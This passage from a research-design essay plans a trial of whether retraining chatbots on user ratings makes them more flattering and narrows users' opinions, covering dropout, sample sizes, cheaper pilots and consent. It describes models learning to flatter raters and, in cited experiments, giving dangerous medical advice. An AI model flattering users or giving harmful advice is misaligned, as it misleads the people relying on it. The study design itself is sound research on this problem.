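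Dropout is a bigger problem here than in most trials because it can change the chatbot. If people who dislike flattery leave, the remaining raters will reward it more, and the next version will flatter more, even if nobody has changed their mind. The researchers should compare each person's ratings of the fixed answers with that person's earlier ratings, and keep surveying people who have stopped using the chatbot.

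Even so, some people will stop answering. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* lost 15% of its participants in three weeks. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year after the first. An 18-week trial might lose 30%.

If more people drop out of one arm than another, the researchers can calculate a best and a worst case for the difference between the arms, known as Lee bounds. Suppose 90% of people finish in one arm and 81% in another. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the first arm's finishers makes the two shares equal and gives one bound. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth instead gives the other. Hackenburg and colleagues used this check because dropout differed between conditions in two of their four persuasion experiments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders remained in both experiments.

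### How many people would it take?

The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for comparing two averages, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, set out with worked examples. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the number of people per arm is

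$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.2^2} = 392.$$

Changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in the average. If homogenisation reduces the standard deviation of opinions by 10%, the number per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.9)^2} \approx 706.$$

Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) use a trial of online therapy for depression to illustrate the difficulty in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*. Among the 210 patients who completed the follow-up, the standard deviation of depression scores was 17% lower with therapy than without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

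The figure of 706 is based on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve. Opinions on divisive issues often bunch at both ends of the scale, which would make the usual tests unreliable. Mills and colleagues recommend Levene's test for such data. If most people were close to the middle and a few were far from it, the required number could more than double.

Both calculations also assume that participants are independent of one another, but people who share a retrained model are not. If one group's model happens to develop a slant, it can push everyone in the group the same way. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance in opinions that lies between groups. With $m$ people in each group, the sample has to grow by a factor of

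$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. This raises the required sample from 392 people per arm to about 1,170, or 12 groups. The table shows how the required sample depends on group size.

| People per group | People needed per arm | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 541 | 28 |
| 50 | 776 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,168 | 12 |
| 500 | 4,304 | 9 |

Adding people to each group soon stops helping, and the experiment would need at least eight groups however large they were. Smaller groups would require fewer people in total but provide fewer ratings for each model. In the original PRISM project, 1,500 people gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 each, so a group of 100 might give around 4,600. That may be enough to change a small model, since Roe and colleagues amplified some traits with only 40 to 160 pairs per cycle.

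Nobody has measured the intraclass correlation for groups that share a retrained chatbot, so 0.02 is a guess. If it were 0.05, each arm would need 24 groups of 100. A pilot with a few groups would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

Adjusting for initial opinions almost always makes estimates more precise, according to *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*. But if initial and final opinions have a correlation of 0.7, adjustment reduces the number of groups needed only from 12 to 10, because it can't remove the differences that the retrained models create between groups.

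The analysis also has to allow for the small number of groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that common methods gave too many false positives without a correction, even with 70 groups. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out that such corrections reduce power. With two arms of this size, making up for that loss would take about one more group per arm.

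About 400 people would be enough in the frozen arm, compared with 1,200 in each of the other three arms, for a total of 4,000. The frozen arm can be smaller because its model never changes, so its participants don't share a version shaped by their group's ratings. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* discusses trials like this, in which only some arms have clustered participants.

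To allow for dropout, the researchers should divide the required sample size by the share of people who stay, as *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* explains. If 30% leave, they have to recruit about 5,700 people. They also need at least 7,200 outsiders, each for one session, if every group in the outsider arm gets 100 new raters in each of six rounds.

Even this trial could miss a small effect. The 2.68-point rise in extremity in the gun control experiment is about 0.11 standard deviations if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 47 groups of 100 in each retrained arm. With 12 groups in each, the trial could rule out strong narrowing but not weak narrowing. The part due to the fourth link would be even smaller, so the ratings of fixed answers are a better test of that link. A shift in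 ratings may be detectable before it affects anyone's opinions through a later version of the chatbot.

### Which cheaper tests could come first?

Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that rewrites the answers people get from their usual chatbot. It would make some participants' answers less agreeable and change only the wording for everyone else, so that both groups experience the same delay and style. After a few months, the researchers would compare the groups' opinions and their choices between fixed answers. This would test the third and fourth links with people's own questions, but it couldn't retrain the company's model and would miss conversations in phone apps.

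A developer could do more by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on an older model when it releases a new one. With 39,200 people in each group, it could detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. To separate the effect of ratings from the effects of a release's other changes, the developer would have to train two versions that differ only in whether user ratings were part of the reward.

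Even with millions of users, such a test compares only two models. One may have turned out more agreeable by chance, as could also happen with one group's model in the four-arm trial. The developer would have to repeat the comparison over several releases to learn what training on ratings generally does.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month field experiment that would test the third link in everyday use. It would measure people's opinions on 8 to 10 policy areas, their confidence and their feelings towards the other side. With 600 to 900 people in three groups, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations, and dropout would raise that threshold. A test of the fourth link would be easy to add, because participants would only have to rate the same pairs of answers at the start and end.

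Simulated users cost even less, but they are poor substitutes for people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. It picked the participant's favourite of the four models 40.1% of the time when it read their real conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own scores and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulations can help researchers find faults in the retraining process before the trial, but they can't show how real people's preferences change.

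### What about consent and company data?

Participants have to agree to use a chatbot that may become worse during the trial. The six-month proposal rules out deception and has researchers tell participants that the study is about AI use and political attitudes. In the four-arm trial, researchers could add that the chatbot will change and may give one-sided or mistaken answers. But if they say they are studying flattery, participants may look for it and rate flattering answers lower. Researchers could withhold that detail until the end if an ethics board agrees, and then let participants withdraw their data.

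Some models gave dangerous medical advice in Roe and colleagues' experiments, so the trial should exclude medical topics, test every version before release and withdraw any that encourages harm. These checks would make the trial safer, but they would also make its loop milder than an unchecked one. They have to be equally strict in every arm, or they could create a difference between arms.

In the debriefing, participants learn which arm they were in and see the strongest arguments their chatbot left out. Another survey a month later would show whether any shift in their opinions has lasted. If it has, the researchers should offer further information, including to people who left early.

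Companies hold the data needed to study existing chatbots. Qiu and colleagues think developers with their own chatbots are well placed to run randomised tests because they have many users and long records. Outside researchers would need to know when each user switched versions, which ratings went into each version and how much weight those ratings had. They would also need to link each person's ratings over time.

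Researchers don't need to read private conversations for this experiment. The six-month proposal would record only anonymised topic categories by default and let people opt out of logging at any time. A company could also run the researchers' analysis on its own computers and release only the totals. For the results to be credible, the researchers should publish their plan in advance and have the right to report whatever they find.
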